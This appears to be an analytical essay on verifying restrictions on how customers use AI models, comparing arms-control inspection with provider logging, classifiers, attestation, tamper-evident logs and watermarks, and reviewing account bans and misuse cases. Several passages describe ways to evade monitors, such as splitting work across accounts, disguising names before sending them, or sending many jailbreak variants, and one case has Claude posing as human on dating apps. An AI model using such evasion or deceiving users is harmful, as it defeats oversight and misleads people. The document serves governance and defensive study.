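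By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged. Space rockets grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known launch centres, while the military put its missiles into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart, which they attributed more to these visible differences than to better satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed limits on missiles with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

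In space, by contrast, military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, American officials were confident that they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 includes no way to verify its ban on such weapons. A decade later, spacecraft could approach and dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused because it regarded the shuttle as civilian, but it struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify that.

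Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations and commerce. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because so many spacecraft could be used as weapons. It also said that information disclosed in inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no treaty, although the same governments agreed to intrusive missile inspections in 1987.

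Other parts of the dataset are weaker. Vaynman and Volpe both rated the technologies and judged how well each case fitted, and a low or high rating leaves out a lot of detail. They found no agreement on motor vehicles but list no attempt to reach one, so a lack of interest would explain the result equally well. Chemical and modern biological technology have identical ratings, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet they put chemical technology in the group where agreements are possible and biological technology in the dead zone. The ratings alone therefore don't explain why one treaty has inspectors and the other has none. Vaynman and Volpe also say that politics and the balance of power matter, and that they are isolating only the effect of technology.

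Access to a site doesn't always let inspectors tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix describes how the victors of the First World War sent inspectors into Germany to enforce limits on arms production. The inspectors were supposed to separate general machinery from machinery made especially for weapons, with 7,000 factories to consider. They had the legal right to inspect, and a defeated Germany could hardly refuse them, but they often couldn't tell which kind of machine they were looking at because many could do both jobs.

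### How a state can show or hide its purpose

Volpe had already written about distinguishability in a 2019 article on 3D printing in nuclear programmes. A state that wants a bomb can buy the same equipment as a state that wants electricity and give the same explanations. To set itself apart, a peaceful state therefore has to do something that a state with military aims would lose too much by imitating.

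Volpe describes several ways to do this. The state can limit its capacity to make bomb material and let inspectors verify the limit. It can rely on foreign suppliers, or leave its plants open to attack, so that it would lose the programme if it broke its word. It can also ask another country or an institution to back its promise. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials in 1967 worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw some value in inspections that would let Moscow verify that Germany was not building a bomb.

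New technology can make hiding forbidden work easier or harder. A 3D printer can make many different parts from digital files, so a visitor to a factory may not be able to tell what the printer is used for. But some printers already contain sensors that send production data to the supplier, and Volpe suggested that suppliers could use this data to confirm that the work is peaceful. He also imagined an inspector finding a file for printing a plutonium sphere, which the company says is for an experiment unrelated to weapons. Even with a perfect record, the inspector would still have to decide whether to believe the company.

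### What four agreements check

None of the following agreements relies on an inspector's ability to read minds. Their drafters found something else to check, with very different results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to a use restriction. It treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The definition also requires the "types and quantities" to be consistent with the permitted purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. An ink maker can easily justify a stock that matches its production, but a firm that makes no ink would struggle to justify a far larger one.

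Under the quantities test, inspectors assess intent by comparing the size of a stock with its stated purpose. Governments declare certain chemicals and facilities, and international inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on these inspections to protect its trade secrets. The test is also weak when small amounts are dangerous, because a few grams of nerve agent can kill but are too little to noticeably change a stock.

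Nuclear inspectors rely more heavily on arithmetic. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries produce material that could fuel a bomb, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency can verify its peaceful use. For each plant and period, the agency's inspectors check a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the measurements were perfect, any result above zero would mean material had gone missing. Because real measurements have errors, inspectors face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as any other monitor. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb. Suppose the errors in a plant's balance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 kg. An alarm set at 13.2 kg would go off in 5% of periods when nothing was stolen and would miss 74% of thefts of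 8 kg. To miss only 5% of those thefts while keeping false alarms at 5%, the operator would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg.

Accounting works without evidence of motive because a bomb maker has to take material from the declared stock or produce it elsewhere. Undeclared production is the main gap. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared.

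The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a definition much like the chemical treaty's, banning biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. But it created no inspectorate and no routine checks, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Inspectors would find quantities hard to check anyway, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and destroy it before they arrive. A well-drafted purpose rule therefore achieves little by itself. The chemical treaty's quantities test can be enforced because inspectors may visit and because stocks of bulk chemicals stay roughly the same size between visits.

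SALT II, which the American and Soviet leaders signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, limited heavy bombers among other weapons. Some of the same airframes also served as tankers or patrol aircraft, so the negotiators agreed to exempt certain aircraft if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform a bomber's mission. A different coat of paint would not qualify, because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can carry. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tankers such features.

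This rule required the owner of the permitted version to make it visibly unfit for the restricted job. Satellites could then confirm this without anyone boarding the aircraft. The method depends on a physical link between the visible feature and the capability. The owner also loses some flexibility, because the tanker can't serve as a bomber in an emergency.

### Where does AI fit?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military systems will probably look like civilian ones, because any sign of a system's purpose will be inside its code. Verifying a limit on a system would require access to its inner workings, which states will refuse because so many of their other forces and products will use the same technology. They predict "insurmountable challenges" for international controls on military AI.

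This is a prediction from the theory, and AI is not one of the 29 episodes. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe exclude components and technologies that only improve other weapons, and the only software in the dataset is cyber weapons. They do quickly rate some excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, both of which they rate as widely integrated and as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. But they warn that including such cases would overstate their evidence, because states have had little reason to limit these technologies.

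For technologies in the dead zone, they advise managing behaviour rather than capabilities. States would watch for the effects of forbidden actions instead of limiting who owns the technology. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. A use restriction on an AI model already works this way, since the customer has the model and the rule concerns what the customer does with it.

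### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a rival state, a provider sells a service, so it can set conditions before the customer gets anything, and it doesn't have to open its own files in return. It can also cut off access to a model it hosts if the customer refuses its checks, whereas a state that rejects inspectors keeps its rockets. Volpe listed dependence on a foreign supplier as a way for a state to make its promises believable, and a customer who relies on one provider is already in a similar position. The provider has less leverage if the customer can switch to a competitor or run an open-weights model.

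A provider that runs the model itself may hold a log of every request and output, which is more complete than anything a Cold War intelligence agency had about its rival. But the inspectors in Germany also had good access, and even a complete list of machines that can make either railway parts or guns doesn't show which they will be used to make. A complete log of outputs shared by permitted and forbidden uses has the same limitation. On an air-gapped system, which has no connection to the provider, there may be no log for the provider to read.

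As in arms control, checking how a model is used can reveal too much, but the problem is worse for some users than for others. To find out whether an intelligence agency's tables of contacts belong to lawful investigations, an inspector would have to see whom the agency is investigating and why. The more of its work the agency does with the model, the more such a check would reveal. Hospitals and banks have secrets too, but they already share many of them with auditors and suppliers under confidentiality agreements. Arms control offers some precedents for partial access. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended its inspections after a set period.

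The comparison with arms control is weakest on counting. Inspectors can check for missing plutonium by comparing a plant's opening and closing stocks. AI outputs can't be checked this way, because copying a table of contacts leaves the original intact, and the provider's records don't change whether a customer copies the table or deletes it. Proposals to monitor AI chips start from something physical, but counting chips measures computing capacity, not how people use it.

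A provider can still count requests, so it could apply a version of the chemical treaty's quantities test. If an agency declares 200 open investigations and then asks for tables on three million people, the quantity doesn't fit the declared purpose, even though each table could be lawful. The test depends on an honest declaration, and a customer could evade it by splitting the work among several accounts or providers. It would also miss forbidden uses that need only one output, such as a script for a single break-in. SALT II's method would require designing the service and its rules so that a version of the product is visibly unfit for the forbidden job.

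Vaynman and Volpe use four features to judge distinguishability, and speed of conversion is the least favourable for an AI provider. A shipyard needs months to turn a merchant ship into a warship, which gives observers time to notice and respond, but an analyst can switch from a permitted search to a forbidden one by typing a different name.

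## What can a provider see of its customers' use, and could technology show it more?

A provider can notice that switch only if it has some record of the names, and that depends on how it supplies the model. The same model may reach a student through a phone app, a bank through a cloud company and a ministry on a network with no outside connection. The provider can read what the student types but never receives the ministry's requests.

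### Who holds the records?

In a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude, the provider runs the model, stores the conversations and manages the accounts. Users have some control over what is stored. For example, Anthropic promises to remove a deleted chat from its back-end storage within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*).

Businesses usually connect their own software to a model through a programming interface. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses, and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud".

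Anthropic describes its default data retention in two ways. *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* states that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Anthropic may keep sessions that its automated systems have flagged for up to two years.

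A business account also hides its end users from the provider. If a bank builds a chatbot for its customers, the provider sees a single account, the bank's, and knows only what the bank passes on about individual users.

Customers with sensitive data can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after processing. The provider still learns something about their use, because its classifiers run while the model answers. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI makes customers on these terms responsible for their own users' compliance.

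When a cloud company resells a model, the records of customers' use go to whichever firm operates the service. The cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, and any retained records stay in that company's environment. Anthropic processes the data on Microsoft Foundry, on a second Amazon service called Claude Platform on AWS, and on a version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. Whether Anthropic handles an Amazon customer's records therefore depends on which of the two Amazon services the customer uses.

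A customer that runs the model on its own servers holds both the model and the records of its use, so the provider knows little beyond who signed the contract. The provider can still keep some control by encrypting the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the customer's machine receives the provider's decryption key only after proving what software it is running. A provider could then end the service by refusing to send the key again.

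On an air-gapped system the provider can't even do that, unless it built in an expiry date. Anthropic had no access to the risk scores for Claude Gov, its model for government customers, while OpenAI limited its military deployment to the cloud.

| How the customer gets the model | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who holds account data | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Provider | Provider | Provider |
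| Logged programming interface | Provider, commonly for up to 30 days and longer if flagged | Provider, for the business but not always for its users | Provider |
| Interface with zero data retention | Customer; provider keeps classifier results or alerts | Provider, as above | Provider |
| Resale: Bedrock, Google-managed Claude | Cloud company, where anyone retains them | Mainly the cloud company | Cloud company; provider through its contract with that company |
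| Resale: Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic, unless the customer has zero retention | Cloud company and Anthropic | Either company |
| Customer's own servers | Customer | Provider has the contract; customer has the users | Customer, unless the model needs a key from the provider |
| Air-gapped system | Customer | As above | Customer; provider can withhold updates |
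| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Nobody, or a download site | Nobody |

A provider sees the least when it releases a model's weights openly. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the law against sexual abuse imagery, lists the signals that remain after a download: where people host the model, who downloads it, how they modify it and what its outputs look like once shared. Many of these are self-reported and easy to fake, and they disappear when a model moves to a private forum. A developer can require contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before the download, which gives it a list of people who have the model but can't constrain what they do next.

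The quality gap between open-weight and closed models gives little protection either. The Singapore Consensus report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A customer who wants privacy for a forbidden use can get it by using a slightly less capable open-weight model.

The table also shows that providers can see the most about ordinary consumers' use, though consumers rarely have access to millions of other people's records. Zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Banks, telephone companies and government agencies do have such records, and they are the most likely to negotiate an arrangement that prevents the provider from seeing their use.

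### How providers monitor the traffic they can see

Monitoring can examine the hardware, the prompts, the model's internal computations or its outputs, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Providers combine programs that judge each exchange as it happens with slower reviews of many exchanges together.

A real-time classifier checks the prompt, the answer or both, and can block the answer before the customer gets it. It needs no stored data, so it works under zero retention. But it uses the least evidence, because it assesses one exchange at a time.

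In account-level review, a provider looks for patterns over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company wants this. A user can try to defeat a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. Each variation may look harmless or like a mistake, but the whole series makes the attempt obvious. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, even for customers who had zero retention agreements.

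A provider can sometimes review patterns of use without keeping the text. In the earlier example, lawful and forbidden work differed only in how often analysts asked about a second, unrelated person. The provider could use a classifier to record a yes or no for each session, then discard everything else. The answers from 400 sessions, which were enough to tell the two kinds of team apart fairly reliably, would fit into 50 bytes. But the provider has to choose the question in advance. If it later learns that another detail separates the two uses, it can't check the discarded conversations for that detail.

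Human reviewers confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but their access to customers' conversations is limited. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations with the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. OpenAI has an arrangement in which it stores content but excludes it from human review unless the law requires that review. Another arrangement, called Safety Retention, allows its staff to read content that the classifiers flag.

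OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer with a zero retention agreement if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This notice protects customers from secret monitoring but gives a customer who is misusing the model time to move the work elsewhere.

### Clio and analysis without reading

In December 2024, Anthropic described another approach, a system called Clio designed to let analysts study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and checks for any remaining private information. Analysts see a map of topics, with the size of each.

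This helped with enforcement. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. It removed the accounts because their pattern of use broke the rules, even though no single conversation did. Anthropic later used the same approach to publish statistics on AI use at work, and its *Commercial Customers* help pages list an article on how Clio protects user data.

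Clio is better suited to finding a new kind of misuse than to checking one customer. It could show that many people are asking Claude to merge personal records, but the group would mix debt collectors, journalists and fraud investigators. Clio's minimum group size, which protects individuals, could also hide a surveillance programme whose activity is a matter of public interest, because a million requests from one account may count as a single user.

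### Monitoring inside the customer's own storage

Businesses, especially regulated ones, resisted the retention rule of June 2026. Within three months, both leading American providers had announced systems that examine many conversations together while the customer keeps the records.

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, and began to roll it out on September 22. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule at the time. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, explains how it works. When a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete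 these records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copy, so it should be able to notice if one goes missing.

Automated programs then look for patterns across related records. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who objects can share the content in its defence.

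Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's programs scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. The flags go directly to the customer, with no need for review by Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a security team that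 adopts the system has a new queue of alerts to staff.

Whether an alert should go to the customer or to Anthropic depends on who is breaking the rule. If a thief steals a bank's password, or an employee uses the bank's account for fraud, it is better to alert the bank, which has good reason to act and can check its own staff and files. But if the customer itself is breaking the rule, such as an agency running a forbidden surveillance programme, the alert goes to the offender, which already knows what it is doing.

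OpenAI's design puts the provider in a better position because it gets a signal whether or not the customer cooperates. But a category and a severity are weak grounds for cutting off a large customer. When breaches are rare, most alerts are false, and a provider that can't read the exchange can't tell which ones are real. An innocent customer may disclose the content to clear its name, but a guilty one may do the same if the output could also have come from a permitted use. A refusal to disclose also proves little, because a law firm or an intelligence agency may have a duty to keep the content secret.

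### What attestation proves

Both systems require the customer to trust programs that the provider wrote. On the customer's own servers, the provider instead has to trust a machine that the customer controls. Attestation, a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran on particular hardware, can help with both problems.

The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip made for this purpose. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software changes the hash. The chip signs the hash with its key, and someone far away can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the hash with that of the program they expected. The program runs in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter.

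A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware loaded a known program. If the program includes a fixed model, the attestation can also prove which model answered. It doesn't prove that the program does what its maker claims, which outsiders can judge only by inspecting the program. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and Google provides no copy for inspection. It also describes Anthropic's white paper on the subject, *Confidential Inference Paper*, as a high-level overview without a working implementation. The white paper lists attestation of the running program among the guarantees that a service should offer.

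Even when the code is open, users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on these systems, notes. Software updates are also difficult, because every new version has a new hash and someone must approve it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, lists updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems.

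### What a tamper-evident log proves

An attested program can keep a log, and a simple technique makes later changes to the log visible. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the entries, and let H be a function that turns any text into a short hash. The program computes

h₁ = H(r₁), and then hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ) for each later entry.

Each hash depends on every entry before it. If the customer deletes the fifth entry or changes one name in it, h₅ and all later hashes change. An auditor who received the latest hash at the end of each month can recompute the chain during an inspection and will see that it no longer matches the hashes received.

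This would work even on an air-gapped system. A common hash function produces a hash of 64 characters, which an official could carry out of the building on paper. If each entry includes some random characters, the hash reveals practically nothing about the content. Once the hash is outside, the agency can't rewrite its records before an inspection without detection.

The chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash, but it can't reveal an exchange that was never logged. To ensure that every exchange is logged, the program that runs the model must write each entry before it releases the answer, and attestation must show that this program was the one running. The customer must also have no second copy of the model on an unlogged machine, which is one reason to encrypt the weights so that only attested machines can decrypt them. Together, these measures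 would give an auditor a complete and authentic record of what the model did under the contract.

### A sealed monitor and an independent auditor

A person or a program still has to read that record. The provider could place a sealed monitor inside the customer's system, attest that it is the agreed program, and let it send out only narrow findings. The findings could go to an independent auditor whom both sides accept, rather than to the provider.

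The monitor could apply the quantities test described earlier by counting the different people named in an agency's requests and reporting only that number. The auditor could compare it with the number of investigations the agency has declared, and the agency wouldn't have to reveal any names to the provider. Attestation proves that the agreed program produced the count from the traffic.

Even so, a determined customer could defeat the count by disguising its data before sending it. The agency could replace every name with "Person A" and restore the names after the model answers. The model would merge the records just as well, and the monitor would count one person. A better monitor might compare phone numbers or travel patterns, but the agency could disguise those too.

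The auditor's access to the agency's files therefore matters more than the seal on the monitor. An auditor with the right clearance could pick 50 requests at random and ask for the legal authority behind each. There is a precedent for stationing such a person on the premises. Regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An intelligence agency would resist an inspector chosen by a private company, but might accept one who already answers to a court or legislature.

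### What chips show about their workload

Scher instead studies how governments that agreed to halt the development of superintelligent AI could check that nobody continued the forbidden research. The study catalogues 28 methods, several of which examine AI chips directly.

The first classifies what a chip is doing from outward signs, such as its power draw, its memory use and which organisation is using it. These signs might distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. But Scher concludes that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to enforce, because how well classification works depends on how the restriction is worded.

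This method is close to useless for enforcing a use restriction, because merging a lawful target's records takes the same computation on the same chip as merging a neighbour's. At best, it can prove what kind of work the chip did and how much. An unexpected jump in volume might justify questioning the customer, but a customer can run a thousand chips for ordinary reasons.

Scher also considers applying classifiers to the prompts, tool calls and outputs that pass through the chips. Many AI companies already do this to find prohibited uses, so checking for forbidden research too would be a small change. The main difficulty is proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything. Users or AI models could disguise the work, and a violator could run it on chips that nobody monitors. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to cover almost all the relevant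 clusters in the world to be confident.

The research case is in one respect easier than the surveillance case. Code for a new training method is unusual, so a specialist who reads it may recognise it, whereas nothing in the analyst's table of contacts shows whether the use is permitted. If inspectors would struggle to prove full coverage for outputs they can recognise, the same methods will be less effective for outputs that look identical in permitted and forbidden use.

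Another of Scher's mechanisms would let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the cryptographic checks that film and software companies use to block unapproved copying, and Scher notes its poor record. A buyer who can watch a film owns a device that decrypts it and has unlimited time to attack that device. Once one buyer succeeds, everyone else can use the copy. A government agency with a model on its own servers is in the same position, with far more skill and money than most film buyers. A provider avoids this problem by keeping the model in its own data centre.

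Even a perfect lock of this kind would control only which model runs. It would stop a customer from replacing an approved model with one whose safeguards have been removed, but not from using the approved model for a forbidden purpose.

### What a watermark proves

A watermark is a hidden signal in an output that identifies the model that produced it. In an image, it may be a faint pattern across the pixels. In text, the model can slightly favour certain words according to a secret key, so that anyone with the key can detect the excess of those words in a long enough passage.

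Of these methods, only watermarks still work once the provider can no longer see the output. In an example from Mai and colleagues, investigators who find a watermarked abuse image on a seized device can tell which model made it. Together with other clues, this may help show that the owner created the image rather than downloaded it. The developer, by contrast, can follow only what people share, not what they generate in private.

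Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade the watermark. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, but Mai and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether retraining removes the watermark.

A table of contacts is also hard to watermark. A text watermark needs some freedom to choose between equally good words, but changing a digit in a phone number makes it wrong. Even if the table did carry a watermark and a newspaper published it, the provider would learn only that its model had produced the table, and perhaps for which customer. It would still have to find out whether the agency had a lawful reason to ask for it.

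### Why a complete log doesn't settle the purpose

Suppose every technique works. The provider or an auditor has proof of which model ran, and a log that is complete and unaltered. Bayes' rule shows what this can add:

odds of forbidden use after reading the log = odds before × (probability of this log under forbidden use ÷ probability of this log under permitted use)

Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that the agency runs a forbidden programme, or odds of 1 to 9. The log contains requests about three million residents in alphabetical order. If such a log is 20 times as likely when the agency runs the forbidden programme as when it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. The cryptography matters here because an agency that could edit its log would have removed those entries.

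Now suppose the log contains 300 tables of contacts, and a lawful investigation and a smaller forbidden programme were equally likely to produce it. The ratio is 1, so the auditor still puts the chance of forbidden use at 10%. Proof that the log is genuine would settle what the customer asked, but it wouldn't change the ratio, because the auditor would still have only the requests themselves as evidence of why the customer made them.

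The log also covers only the steps that involve the model. It doesn't show how the agency obtained the phone records, or whether a judge approved the search. Nor does it show what happens after the model returns the table, when an analyst may file it, pass it to another agency or use it to choose whom to arrest. Attested logging could extend to the databases on either side, but the customer would have to open each one, and a person could still bypass the logs by reading a name off one screen and typing it into another.

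Classified work makes usage logs even harder to interpret. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI consider what happens when a customer combines a model with data or equipment that its developer has never seen. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give undisclosed software flaws and government-held expertise as examples. They argue that developers can't predict all the ways people will use their models, and that restricted assets are especially hard to assess. A provider that doesn't know what a lawful classified operation looks like can't say how likely a given log would be under permitted or forbidden use.

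### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Closer monitoring exposes people who have broken no rule, and stored conversations can reach people whom neither the provider nor the customer expected to see them. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Conversations that were never stored can't be leaked or obtained by court order. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) compares some conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer. Altman has a commercial interest in making this comparison as OpenAI's chief executive, but I think it is fair.

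When an analyst uses a model for surveillance, the requests contain the personal records of the people under investigation. If the provider kept those requests for 30 days to look for mass surveillance, it would hold a second copy of records that those people never agreed to have collected. That copy would give hackers and foreign governments another target.

Scher warns that governments could misuse verification tools for political repression and excessive surveillance, and that some of these tools would need extremely careful design. The danger is greatest for tools that read content across many customers, because whoever controls the classifier can switch it from biological weapons to criticism of a minister just by changing its instructions. Attestation helps by letting customers check that nobody has changed the classifier, provided that they can inspect it.

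Monitoring seems justified when the content provides real evidence of misuse and a missed case could be disastrous, as with an attempt to build a weapon. The sealed designs of 2026 also considerably reduce the loss of privacy. The case for reading more of the traffic is much weaker when the rule concerns purpose, and both permitted and forbidden uses produce the same outputs. Lawful users would then suffer the full loss of privacy, and the provider would be little better at telling them from users who break the rule. Counting requests and letting a cleared auditor open a sample of case files would expose fewer people and produce better evidence.

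## What kinds of forbidden use have AI companies caught?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports, in which each company selects a few cases of misuse and describes in detail what happened and how it responded. Anthropic also counts the accounts it bans, but these counts cover a huge number of accounts with almost no detail.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The earliest published count was 1.1 million, for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The total fell to 690,000 in Anthropic's mid-2025 update and then began to rise.

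| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals mix forbidden uses with other breaches, such as sign-ups from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. They also count accounts rather than people. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic linked a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to one company. The rise in 2026 may therefore be due more to mass-produced accounts than to more people breaking the rules.

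The share of appeals that succeed is not a false alarm rate, because calculating that rate would require the number of permitted users Anthropic never banned. It is also not the share of bans that were mistaken, because not every banned user appeals. Someone with thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to, and an innocent user may move to another chatbot instead. But the jump from 3% to 11% deserves an explanation, because the 42,000 bans reversed in six months locked out a lot of people.

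Anthropic has published a more detailed study of a much smaller group, 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. The group may not include every account it banned for this reason.

### Twelve cases and what exposed them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and weapons design. OpenAI often publishes one case at a time, as in *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which helps organisations that have been hacked, so Google can sometimes start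 from a victim and work back to the attacker.

The table covers twelve cases from different fields. The first comes from a report that Anthropic published in November 2025, the fifth and sixth from OpenAI, and the rest from Anthropic's 2026 report. The companies made the attributions themselves. They often disclose only that an internal investigation found an account, so the last column gives the most informative evidence they published, which may not be what first alerted them.

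| Forbidden use | Innocent use of similar outputs | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to break into about 30 organisations | Authorised security tests | Volume: fast, sustained activity |
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station | Local news scripts and staff contracts | Outside tip from investigators |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Marketing and open campaigning | Outside tip from OpenAI |
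| A network of about 70 fake news sites | Rewriting and translating news | Infrastructure: shared hosting and near-identical articles |
| Covert comments on American tariffs | Ordinary political comment | Stated intent, including in work reports |
| Promotion of a sham think tank | Promotion of a real one | Linked accounts and the website they promoted |
| A phone interception system for Mali's intelligence service | Interception under a court order | Stated intent: a request to remove the warrant check |
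| Dossiers on religious leaders for the Chinese state | Journalism and biographical research | Stated intent: official templates and instructions |
| Buying restricted goods for Russian defence customers | Ordinary purchasing | Stated intent: briefings on evading trade controls |
| Dating apps that passed off AI as people | Companion apps that disclose the AI | Linked accounts and the developers' own documents |
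| A grant application to make a virus spread more easily | Vaccine and drug research | Content, then the military institute involved |
| Training Alibaba's models on Claude's answers | Help with coding and reasoning | Linked accounts, volume and a repeated prompt |

Four cases rest mainly on what customers wrote about their own aims, and another four on links between accounts, servers or websites. Two began with outside tips, and one stood out because of its volume. Only the virus case started with the content of a request, when a classifier blocked help with the grant application. Even then, Anthropic investigated further partly because the work was planned for a military research institute.

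Customers often revealed their aims by using the model for office work as well as the forbidden task. The Russian buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the buyer also asked Claude to write briefings telling a director how to get around European export controls. The man in Bangladesh named his program "fake_news_3.py".

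On the dating apps, by contrast, none of the conversations revealed the deception. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, where users know they are talking to an AI. The forbidden part was the advertising, which promised that everyone on the apps was human.

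Sometimes a provider can act only because the customer has also broken a rule that is easier to enforce. Two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design. The company conceded that in such technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It banned the researchers' accounts because they had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

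### Building a surveillance system and using one

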